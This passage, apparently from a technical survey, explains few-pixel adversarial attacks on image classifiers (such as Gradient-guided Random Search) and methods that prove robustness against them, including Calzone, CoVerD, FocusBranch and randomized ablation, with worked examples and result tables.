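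Φ_i = Σ_c max(−g_ic(1 − x_ic), g_ic x_ic).

Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the gradients of the margin are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising red to 1 and lowering green and blue to 0 gives the largest predicted decrease in the margin, 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.72. For pixels that the attack has already changed, the drop score is the predicted amount by which each change currently lowers the margin. Restoring the pixels with the lowest drop scores is therefore predicted to raise the margin least.

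The researchers ran a search on images set aside for this purpose and stopped it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each stop they took 64 images that the search had not yet broken and ran the network on every possible single addition and removal. They then compared the true order of the effects with the predicted order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

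Before step 1,000, the rank correlation on four ImageNet networks trained against L-infinity changes was 0.63 to 0.65 for drop scores but 0.06 to 0.12 for add scores. The gradient was a fair guide to which pixels to remove but almost no guide to which to add. The error bound is the same in both directions, so it does not explain the difference. On the two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong, Huang and Liu trained against changes to few pixels, both correlations were negative, from −0.14 to −0.24, so following the gradient was slightly worse than choosing at random.

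The highest-ranked pixels can be the worst candidates to change. The study compared predicted and true changes in the margin for the 0.1% of unused pixels with the highest add scores, where a negative change helps the attack.

| Network | Predicted, top 0.1% | True, top 0.1% | True, low-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 | +0.003 |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 | +0.006 |
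| CIFAR-10, Gowal PreAct ResNet-18 | −0.461 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag ResNet-18 | −0.564 | −0.110 | −0.013 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top-ranked pixels helps the attack, but five to six times less than predicted. On the two ImageNet networks, changing them hurts the attack on average, and more than changing low-ranked pixels does. These measurements come from images that had already withstood hundreds of attack steps, so they may not hold for unmodified images, on which GreedyPixel computes its ranking, or for images that are easy to attack.

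### Gradient-guided Random Search

The study turns its measurements into an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), that follows five rules.

1. Keep a change only if it lowers the true margin, never because the gradient predicts that it will.
2. Choose pixels to add by their add scores, but follow the ranking loosely.
3. Choose pixels to remove by their drop scores, and follow that ranking more closely.
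4. Give a new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient indicate, and spend no further steps on adjusting it.
5. After proposing to add or remove a pixel, do not propose it again until the search has accepted a change.

A temperature T controls how closely the search follows a ranking. The chance of choosing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals. For removals, it also reverses the sign of the drop score so that pixels with small contributions tend to be removed first. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average pixel at T = 4, and e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely at T = 1.

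A high temperature limits the damage from a useless saliency map. If the scores follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the true effects on average, the search accepts at least exp(−1/(2T²)) times as many proposals as it would with random choices. The loss is therefore at most 3% at T = 4 and at most 39% at T = 1. Scores on the three robust convolutional networks for ImageNet have much more extreme outliers than a bell curve, so at T = 2 or below the search would in effect choose among one to three of about 50,000 pixels. In a trial on 500 images, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 raised the share of images the attack failed to break from 7.4% to 13.0% on one network and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another.

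The colour indicated by the colour rule was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time.

GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours. Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute the add scores of the unchanged pixels and the drop scores of the changed ones from the current gradient.
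2. Draw q pixels to add and q to remove, leaving out those already proposed since the last accepted change. If too few remain on either side, clear this list first.
3. Restore the q removed pixels, give the new ones their indicated colours, and run the network forward and backward on the result.
4. If the margin has fallen, move to the new image and clear the list of proposed pixels. Otherwise return to the previous image and keep the list.

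The number q starts at 80% of k and shrinks on a fixed schedule, as in Sparse-RS, and the attack ends when the margin becomes negative. Each step takes as much compute as three forward passes. A full run of 10,000 steps therefore takes as much compute as 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for sparse-AutoAttack.

In 17 of the 18 main settings, GRS left fewer images unbroken than sparse-AutoAttack, or at most one percentage point more. The exception is the CIFAR-10 network that Sehwag and colleagues trained against L2 changes, where GRS left 6.4% unbroken and sparse-AutoAttack left 4.7%. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack combined.

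The study also tested the attack with parts removed. When GRS accepts every proposal, the share of images it fails to break rises by 9 to 29 percentage points. The gradient matters much less. In an earlier version of GRS, tested on five CIFAR-10 settings, choosing pixels at random instead of using the gradient raised that share by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and using random extreme colours instead of those the gradient indicated raised it by 0.9 to 2.5. Removing every use of the gradient raised it by 1.3 to 5.9 points. Even this may overstate the gradient's value, because both versions ran for 10,000 steps, although a step without a gradient takes only a third as much computation.

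On sTRADES, one of the two networks trained against few-pixel changes, GRS broke 3.4 points more images than Sparse-RS, even though the measured scores showed no benefit from following the gradient. This result remains unexplained, but measurements of single additions and removals evidently miss something that helps over a full run.

### Verified explanations

The maps described so far are all estimates, so they cannot justify leaving pixels out of a proof. A verified explanation can, because it is a set of pixels with a proof that the label stays the same as long as those pixels keep their values, even if all the others change within stated limits.

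*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces FaVeX, an algorithm for computing such sets. A simple version starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each pixel, a verifier checks whether the label can change when this pixel and all previously freed pixels vary together. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the pixel becomes free. If the verifier finds an attack or runs out of time, the pixel stays fixed and joins the explanation. The order in which pixels are tried affects the explanation's content and size, but every order produces a valid explanation. A saliency map could therefore set the order without making the explanation invalid. FaVeX sets it using the score differences that its verifier bounds.

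In an example with nine inputs, the verifier frees the first five, finds an attack when the sixth also varies, and runs out of time on the seventh. It then frees the eighth and runs out of time on the ninth. The explanation therefore consists of inputs 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 may not matter. To address this, De Palma and colleagues list unresolved inputs separately and let them vary in later checks. With this change, the verifier finds attacks for inputs 8 and 9, and only 7 remains unresolved.

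Explanations can be large for realistic networks. For one digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the standard explanation covers much of the image, even though each free pixel may change by only 0.25. The separate list of pixels for which the verifier found attacks makes the result easier to read, since these pixels cover only a small part of the digit.

Under a pixel budget, a changed pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, so limits such as 0.25 are too narrow. A set of pixels is sufficient if keeping its pixels unchanged guarantees the label, whatever values the other pixels take. Every successful attack must then change at least one pixel in the set, so an exhaustive search can skip combinations that avoid it. If a 28 by 28 image has a sufficient set of 100 pixels, the search needs to check 100 single pixels instead of 784, and 73,350 pairs instead of 306,936.

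Several sufficient sets can also bound the safe radius directly. Suppose an image has m sufficient sets and no pixel belongs to more than one of them. An attacker who changes m − 1 pixels can alter at most m − 1 of the sets, so at least one set keeps all its original values and guarantees the label. The safe radius is therefore at least m − 1. A single sufficient set gives only the trivial bound of 0.

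Finding enough separate sets to be useful is hard, because each set must guarantee the label whatever the rest of the image shows. Let S be a sufficient set for a picture of a 7, and T one for a picture of a 1. If S and T had no pixel in common, one could copy the 7 onto S and the 1 onto T, and the classifier would have to give the resulting image both labels. Every sufficient set for the 7 must therefore overlap with every sufficient set for every image with a different label, which tends to make the sets large. To prove a safe radius of 9 on a 28 by 28 image, one would need ten separate sets averaging at most 78 pixels. The proof for each set must let most of the image vary. A direct proof for nine pixels lets only nine vary at a time, but it has to cover many more sets of pixels.

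The bound can be far too low even when every sufficient set is known. Suppose a classifier outputs "white" if at least five of nine pixels are brighter than 0.5. For an all-white image, the smallest attack darkens five pixels, so the safe radius is 4. Any five pixels form a sufficient set, but nine pixels cannot contain two such sets without overlap, so m is 1 and the bound is 0.

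## Proving that no small set of pixels changes the label

Proving that changing five pixels never alters the label of a 28 by 28 image by checking each set of five pixels separately means covering about 2.4 trillion sets. At a million sets per second, this would take 28 days for a single image. Verifiers for few-pixel attacks save time by covering many sets at once, computing a lower bound on the margin across a whole family of altered images. If the bound is positive, every image in the family keeps its label. Otherwise, the verifier splits the family into smaller ones and computes a bound for each.

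This approach avoids both gaps in the lower bounds of L0-TRE, because the bound covers every legal pixel value and applies to the margin.

### Linear relaxation

A ReLU network alternates between weighted sums and the function max(0, z). With only weighted sums, the margin would be a linear function of the pixels and easy to minimise. Linear relaxation approximates this linear case by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines.

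Suppose a unit's input z always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit simply outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. If l is negative and u is positive, then

0 ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The upper line meets the ReLU function at both ends of the range. A verifier can use z instead of 0 as the lower line if z fits more closely.

The verifier bounds the network's units one layer at a time. For each unit, it replaces the ReLUs in earlier layers with their upper or lower lines, depending on the sign of the weight, until only a linear function of the pixels remains. The minimum and maximum of such functions over the allowed images give the unit's range, which the verifier uses to bound the next layer. At the last layer, the same procedure produces a linear function that never exceeds the margin, so the function's minimum over the allowed images is a proven lower bound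 on the margin.

The relaxation loses more precision when the ranges are wider. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU function is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l) for a range from l to u. The gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 and 0.05 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Errors in one layer also widen the ranges in the next. Splitting a family of images helps because smaller families tend to have narrower ranges.

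### The k largest contributions

A pixel budget makes the set of allowed images non-convex, but a linear function g still has a simple minimum over it. Let w be the coefficient of a grey pixel in g, let x be the pixel's original value, and let a and b be the lowest and highest legal values. The most that changing this pixel can lower g is

D = max(w(x − a), w(x − b)).

For a colour pixel, D is the sum of this quantity over the three colour values. The effects of different pixels on a linear function simply add up, so the worst attack changes the k pixels with the largest D. If x₀ is the original image, the minimum is

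g(x₀) − (the sum of the k largest values of D).

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example with three inputs that range from −1 to 1. The original values are −0.3, 0 and 0.65, and an attacker may change two of them. One hidden unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 for the original values. Changing the inputs one at a time can lower this sum by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. Subtracting the two largest reductions gives a lower bound of 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 for two changes, while letting all three inputs vary would give −12.

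The upper bound is 9.55 with the two largest contributions and 12 with all three. The narrower range shrinks the gap at z = 0 from 6 to about 5.02. This raises the small network's proven minimum output from −1 to 0.05, so only the tighter calculation proves that the output stays positive.

One pass over the pixels finds the k largest contributions, however many sets of k pixels there are. But the bound alone is usually too loose for a whole image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it at k = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks and compared it with Calzone, a verifier that always reaches the right answer given enough time.

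| Network | Classified correctly | Safe against any one-pixel change | Proved by the bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall PGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMed PGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmall PGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMed PGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

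Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The third column gives the exact robust accuracy at k = 1 on these images, which no attack could establish. On CIFAR-10, for example, changing one pixel can change the label of 9 of the 70 correctly classified images.

The failures in the last column occur partly because the calculation picks the worst pixel separately for each hidden unit. A pixel in the top left corner may have the largest effect on one unit and a pixel in the centre on another. The ranges allow for both effects, although an attacker who changes a single pixel cannot produce both.

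### Covering designs and Calzone

A verifier can also let only some of the pixels vary. If it proves that no change to a block of 50 pixels alters the label, the proof also covers all 2,118,760 sets of five pixels inside the block. A full proof then needs a covering design, which is a family of blocks where every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block.

For seven pixels and k = 2, the following seven blocks form a covering design:

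{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Each of the 21 pairs lies in exactly one block, so seven proofs replace 21. Larger blocks save far more proofs on a 28 by 28 image. For k = 5, the number of blocks must be at least 2.4 trillion divided by the number of five-pixel sets in each block. Real designs need more blocks because some of these sets lie in more than one block.

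| Pixels per block | Five-pixel sets in a block | Blocks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75,287,520 | 32,369 |

Large blocks are harder to prove, however. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) presents Calzone, which manages this trade-off. When Calzone fails to prove a block, it covers that block with smaller ones and tries each of them. This can continue down to blocks of exactly k pixels, where an exact solver decides.

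Calzone chooses the block sizes before the main run. It tests random blocks of each size to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes, then looks for the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected time. Suppose every check takes 0.01 seconds and a failed block splits into 100 smaller ones, all of which pass. If 90% of the large blocks pass, the average large block takes 0.01 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.11 seconds. If only half pass, it takes 0.51 seconds, and starting with smaller blocks may be faster.

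### Blocks of different sizes in CoVerD

Covering designs with very few sets exist for certain numbers of points, often as patterns from finite geometry, but an image's pixel count, such as 784, rarely matches one of these numbers. CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, can start from a pattern with more points than the image has pixels and remove the extra points.

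For example, suppose the image has only five pixels. Deleting points 6 and 7 from the seven-point design above leaves the blocks {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5}, plus {1}, which is no longer useful. The six useful blocks still cover all ten pairs, but two have three pixels and four have two.

CoVerD has many such patterns to choose from, and building them all would take too much time and memory, so it predicts each pattern's distribution of block sizes and combines this with estimates of how long blocks of each size take to verify. The average size is easy to predict. In the example, each of the seven points belongs to three blocks, so deleting any two points leaves 5 × 3 = 15 memberships, or an average of 15/7 ≈ 2.1 pixels per block, including the block {1}.

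CoVerD was up to 5.1 times faster than Calzone on average, and it settled some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes.

### The convex hull of the allowed images

Calzone and CoVerD let all pixels in a block change together. Their analysis of a 100-pixel block therefore covers images with 100 changed pixels, even if the attacker may change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen exclude these extra images by using only the k largest contributions inside each block. They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the same linear function.

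Their proof describes the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every image the attacker can make by changing at most k pixels. For each pixel of a grey image, they measure the fraction of the available change that the attacker has used. This fraction is 0 if the pixel keeps its value and 1 if it reaches the lowest or highest legal value. If a pixel may range from −1 to 1 and starts at 0.7, a change to 0.3 uses 0.4 of the 1.7 available in that direction, or about 0.235. The convex hull consists of all images with legal pixel values whose fractions add up to at most k. For colour images, a pixel's fraction is the largest among its three colour values.

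The limits on single values form a box, and the limit on the sum forms a polytope that resembles a ball in the L1 norm. The hull is their intersection. With a budget of one pixel, for example, the hull includes the halfway blend of two one-pixel attacks, in which each of the two changed pixels has a fraction of at most 0.5.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set and over its convex hull, so the sum of the k largest contributions is the exact minimum over both. If the resulting bound on the margin is still too low, the error comes from replacing the ReLU units with lines.

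Using the polytope without the box can loosen the bounds considerably, even though it adds little volume. With 20 pixels and k = 2, the polytope has only about 0.002% more volume than the hull, and the excess shrinks further as the number of pixels grows. The bounds loosen because the polytope has corners far outside the legal range, where a single pixel uses the whole budget. In the three-input example, the input that starts at 0.65 could fall to 0.65 − 2 × 1.65 = −2.65, which lowers the bound for the hidden unit from −10.6 to −19.15. In tests on random blocks of up to 200 pixels, using the polytope alone did worse at k = 5 and 6 than ignoring the budget and letting the whole block vary.

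CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16, when it used the sum of the k largest contributions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured this on the hardest problems from CoVerD's own tests, with eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on problems that both versions solved within minutes.

### FocusBranch and its focus sets

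Every block in these verifiers must contain all the pixels an attack changes. Deng and colleagues relax this requirement in FocusBranch, which allows some changed pixels outside the block. Each family of attacks has a focus set S and a level l, and at most k − l of the changed pixels may lie outside S. An attack that uses the full budget of k pixels must therefore change at least l pixels in S.

In the paper's example, an image has eight pixels, the budget is four, the focus set is {1,3,7,8} and the level is 2. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to the family because only pixels 5 and 6 lie outside the focus set. An attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not belong because pixels 2, 4 and 5 all lie outside it.

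The largest possible fall in a linear function again has a simple formula. FocusBranch adds the l largest contributions in the focus set to the k − l largest among all remaining pixels. Suppose the contributions of pixels 1 to 8 are 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. (These numbers are invented but lead to the same choice of pixels as in the paper.) The two largest in the focus set belong to pixels 1 and 7, and the two largest among the rest belong to pixels 2 and 4. These four contributions sum to 2.4. Without the focus set, the four largest contributions belong to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and sum to 2.8.

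If the linear function is 2.35 for the original image, neither sum is small enough for a proof. FocusBranch then covers the focus set with smaller sets. The sets {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8} contain every pair from {1,3,7,8}, so they cover the whole family.

| Focus set at level 2 | Pixels with the largest total effect | Sum | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3,7,8} | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 2.4 | −0.05 |
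| {1,3,7} | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 2.4 | −0.05 |
| {1,3,8} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| {3,7,8} | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 2.2 | 0.15 |

The bounds for {1,3,8} and {3,7,8} are positive, so only {1,3,7} needs further work. Splitting it into pairs gives bounds of 0.05 for {1,3}, 0.15 for {3,7} and −0.05 for {1,7}.

A pair at level 2 cannot shrink further, so FocusBranch adds pixels. It raises the level to 3 and tries {1,7} with each of the other six pixels. Four of the six sets pass. The other two, {1,2,7} and {1,4,7}, both lead to the four-pixel set {1,2,4,7}, which an exact solver has to check. In practice the search often ends sooner, because FocusBranch recomputes the linear relaxation for every family and the ranges narrow as the families shrink.

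This example covers only attacks that change at most two pixels outside {1,3,7,8}. A full proof starts from a family that contains every attack, whose focus set is either empty or includes all pixels.

Low levels can save many checks. On a 28 by 28 image with k = 5, a one-pixel focus set at level 1 covers all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that include that pixel. If all 784 one-pixel focus sets pass, the proof is complete. FocusBranch also skips any focus set that contains a smaller one already covered by a proof. For example, if {1,3} passes at level 2, the search can skip {1,3,5} at level 3.

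FocusBranch tests sample families to choose the starting level and the sizes of later focus sets. On fully connected networks, where every unit takes all outputs of the previous layer as input, it usually starts below level k. On convolutional networks it almost always starts at level k, where all changed pixels must lie in the focus set, as in CoVerD. Units in convolutional networks often depend on only a small patch of the image, so if even one changed pixel may lie anywhere, it can fall on the most influential spot, which makes the bound much looser.

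### Mixed-integer programming for the last cases

When a focus set has k pixels at level k and its bound is still not positive, FocusBranch turns to mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP. This is a method for solving problems with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver treats each ReLU unit exactly. For a unit with input z between l and u and output h, it uses a switch s that is either 0 or 1 and the conditions

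h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The output must be 0 if s is 0 and z if s is 1. The solver then looks for values of the k pixels that produce a different label, and either returns an attack or shows that none exists.

The number of possible switch settings doubles with every undecided unit, so this step can take a long time. FocusBranch avoids it for most images, and used the solver in only 206 (7.4%) of the 2,799 proofs it completed in the main tests. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch proved 1,599 cases, while a program that gave the whole problem to the solver proved 1,245. That program proved none on convolutional networks.

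### Results on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on six fully connected networks for MNIST and seven convolutional networks (four for MNIST, two for Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10). The networks have 384 to 34,688 neurons. They used 100 images for most networks and ten each for the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network.

A candidate case is a correctly classified image paired with a pixel budget at which no successful attack is known. For the grey images, the σ-zero attack ruled out many vulnerable cases in advance. Each case had a time limit of 30 minutes, or an hour for the largest network.

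| Budget k | Candidate cases | Proved | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |
| Total | 3,189 | 2,799 | 87.8% |

At k = 5, the original CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 cases, and CoVerD with the k largest contributions proved 375. FocusBranch proved more cases than this stronger version of CoVerD on both fully connected networks (367 against 179) and convolutional networks (274 against 196).

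Part of this lead comes from better use of the hardware, because FocusBranch sends many families to a GPU at once while the CoVerD versions process them separately. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests at k = 5 and 6, and at k = 3 for the two networks with ten images, on one GPU without parallel processing. FocusBranch still proved more cases in total, 432 against 352 for CoVerD, and was 2.9 times faster on the cases that both proved. But on convolutional networks it proved 140 cases and CoVerD proved 155, so the new way of splitting attacks mainly helps with fully connected networks.

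Small differences between the verifiers' results are weak evidence that one is better. In these single-GPU tests on one network at k = 5, FocusBranch proved 15 cases and the other verifier proved 18, but in a second run with the same settings FocusBranch proved 18 and the other proved 12. Timing noise can change which block sizes a verifier selects, and the block sizes determine whether it finishes borderline cases before the time limit.

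On CIFAR-10, the network classified nine of ten images correctly, and attacks were already known for four of those nine. FocusBranch proved that four of the remaining five are robust at k = 3, so the network's robust accuracy on this tiny sample is 40% or 50%, depending on the fifth image.

### From proofs to a mean safe radius

Deng and colleagues do not report mean safe radii, but their counts give lower bounds on them. Robust accuracy lies between the share of images with a proof and the share without a known attack. At k = 3, on the eleven networks tested with 100 images, every image without a known attack has a proof, so the two shares are equal and give the exact robust accuracy. Robust accuracy cannot rise as k grows, so it is at least as high at k = 1 and k = 2.

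For afc1, a fully connected digit network, robust accuracy on the 100 images is 90% at k = 3, 70–72% at k = 4, 52–57% at k = 5 and 29–46% at k = 6. The mean safe radius is the sum of robust accuracy over all budgets, so it is at least

3 × 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.29 = 4.21 pixels.

The same calculation works for the other ten networks. The networks whose names start with "afc" had training against few-pixel attacks.

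| Network | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | Mean safe radius, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, afc1 | 90% | 70–72% | 52–57% | 29–46% | 4.21 |
| MNIST, afc2 | 94% | 87–88% | 70–79% | 38–68% | 4.77 |
| MNIST, afc3 | 92% | 84% | 67–74% | 42–66% | 4.69 |
| MNIST, afc4 | 89% | 85% | 70–73% | 49–61% | 4.71 |
| MNIST, afc5 | 89% | 80% | 61–70% | 29–60% | 4.37 |
| MNIST, bfc1 | 91% | 81–82% | 47–68% | 13–59% | 4.14 |
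| MNIST, bcv1 | 87% | 81% | 69–73% | 49–64% | 4.60 |
| MNIST, bcv2 | 84% | 74% | 67% | 55–62% | 4.48 |
| MNIST, bcv3 | 90% | 85% | 72–76% | 41–68% | 4.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bcv6 | 66% | 58% | 34–49% | 18–45% | 3.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bcv7 | 68% | 54–60% | 32–54% | 4–47% | 2.94 |

A low figure in the last column may only mean that proofs were hard to find, so the column does not rank the networks by robustness. Some networks can still be compared by capping every radius at six pixels. The capped mean lies between 4.21 and 4.65 for afc1, since robust accuracy at k = 1 and k = 2 is at most 100%, and between 4.77 and 5.29 for afc2. By this measure, afc2 is more robust than afc1 on the images tested. The ranges for bfc1 and afc1 overlap, so these bounds do not show which of the two is more robust.

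The published counts give no useful upper bound on the uncapped mean. For afc1, 46 images have no known attack that changes six or fewer pixels. Deng and colleagues recorded the size of the smallest known attack for each image, so publishing these sizes would give an upper bound.

Sampling error matters more here than in tests on thousands of images. For afc1, the individual lower bounds have a standard deviation of about 1.8 pixels, so the standard error of their mean is about 0.18. The figure of 4.21 is a proven bound for the 100 images, but only an estimate for other digits.

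It is also well above the estimate of 2.1 that Ruan and colleagues reported for their small digit classifier. That classifier takes images with 196 pixels instead of 784, and afc1 was specially trained, so the difference does not show that either method is wrong.

### Larger networks and real hardware

FocusBranch relied heavily on the MILP solver for its largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, even at k = 3. Colour images are also difficult because changing three pixels can change nine values. The attacks described earlier test CIFAR-10 networks at k = 20 and ImageNet networks at k = 50, far more pixels than these proofs cover. Certificates for altered classifiers avoid some of this work, but they don't apply to the original classifier.

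Errors in a verifier's code can also undermine a proof. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a library that includes the bound from the k largest contributions, certified some images as safe even though attacks on them were already known. The method is sound, but the code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, and some networks take inputs rescaled to another range.

Even correct verification code usually proves a statement about an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision with downward rounding. Calculated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. Reordered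 as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the sum gives 1. Parallel hardware may even use different orders on different runs.

Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences. A hidden mechanism changes the deployed network's labels on some hardware or at some levels of precision, while the idealised network behaves normally. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs correctly. Their argument also applies to few-pixel verifiers that analyse only the idealised network.

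If nobody has tampered with the network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so it mainly affects proofs whose lower bound is barely above zero. Requiring the bound to exceed a proven limit on the rounding error would remove this risk. But the limit must hold for every order of operations the hardware might use, and Szász and colleagues argue that such guarantees are much harder to compute. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known limits, as a possible alternative.

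## Certificates from classifying with most pixels hidden

Proofs about a trained network, such as those of Deng and colleagues, get harder as the network grows. Another approach is to build a classifier for which we can bound an attacker's influence by counting, whatever network it contains. Levine and Feizi introduced such a classifier in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). It makes many copies of an image, and each copy shows only s randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. A network labels every copy, and the label with the most votes wins. An attacker who changes a few pixels can influence only the copies in which at least one of those pixels is visible.

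### How many votes an attacker can change

An image with d pixels has C(d, s) possible copies. Suppose for now that the network labels all of them, and that an attacker changes k pixels. A copy that shows none of the changed pixels is the same before and after the attack, so the network gives it the same label. The share of such copies is

q = C(d − k, s) / C(d, s).

If q is the share of copies that hide every changed pixel, the attack can affect only the other copies, so no label's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than Δ = 1 − q. For example, if an image has ten pixels and each copy shows two, there are 45 possible copies, and nine of them show any given pixel. Changing one pixel can therefore switch at most 20% of the votes, and a label with more than 70% keeps its majority.

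In general, a label is safe against every change of k pixels if its share exceeds 0.5 + Δ. For a digit with d = 784, s = 45 and k = 8,

q = (739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62.

An attack on eight pixels can switch at most 38% of the votes, so a winning share above about 0.88 certifies the label.

The argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size. It also holds for any new colours of the changed pixels.

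A second rule compares the winner with the runner-up. The winner can lose at most Δ and the runner-up can gain at most Δ, so a lead of more than 2Δ also certifies the label. In the digit example, a winning share of 0.80 fails the first rule, but if no other label has more than 0.03, the lead is at least 0.77. This exceeds 2Δ ≈ 0.76, so the label is certified under the second rule.

### Estimating the shares from a sample

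A digit has about 4 × 10⁷³ possible copies with 45 visible pixels, so the classifier has to estimate the shares from a random sample. Levine and Feizi label 1,000 copies to find the likely winning label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. They took this procedure from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which deals with the L2 norm.

The estimate may be too high by chance, so the certificate uses the lower end of a confidence interval. Suppose 8,800 of the 10,000 copies receive the winning label. The observed share of 0.880 is above the 0.878 required for eight pixels, but the 95% lower bound is about 0.875, so the image gets no certificate for eight pixels. If 8,850 copies receive the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.880 and the image gets the certificate.

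At 95% confidence, each image has up to a 5% chance that its lower bound is too high, a risk that a verifier's proof does not have. Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, and the median certificates stayed the same.

The guarantee applies to the vote over all possible copies. In practice, the classifier estimates the winner from a sample of copies and abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 0.45% of the digits at s = 45.

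### How many pixels to show

Showing more pixels helps the network classify each copy but also makes each copy more likely to include a changed pixel. Even if every copy receives the same label, the certificate fails when at least half of the copies show a changed pixel. Each choice of s therefore sets a ceiling on k. The ceilings below follow from the formula, and the other figures are Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST.

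| Visible pixels s | Test accuracy | Ceiling on certified pixels | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | 101 | none |
| 25 | 93.1% | 21 | 5 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 11 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 5 | 4 |

The median is over the whole test set, with misclassified images ranked below those with a certificate of 0. At s = 5 the classifier misclassifies most images, so there is no median certificate.

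On ImageNet, the formula's upper limit restricts the certificates more than the votes do. With 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible, the formula can certify at most 34 changed pixels, and the median certificate among correctly classified photographs is 33. A better network could hardly enlarge these certificates, though it could classify more photographs correctly. Over all 400 test photographs, the median certificate is 16 pixels, so at least half of the photographs are safe when an attacker changes up to 16 pixels. The mean safe radius of this voting classifier is therefore at least 8 pixels.

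The input must also distinguish hidden pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi encode each grey value v as the pair (v, 1 − v) and each hidden pixel as (0, 0). When they filled hidden pixels with the average colour instead, the median certified robustness fell from 8 pixels to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10.

### Random values instead of hidden pixels

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) make random copies of an image by keeping each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replacing it with a random one. Any copy can come from either the original or the attacked image, usually with different probabilities. Lee and colleagues group the copies by the ratio of these probabilities and consider the worst possible network with the observed share of votes for the winning label. This network gives that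 label to the copies whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor. If the label still gets more than half the votes after the attack, the attack cannot change the prediction of any network with that share.

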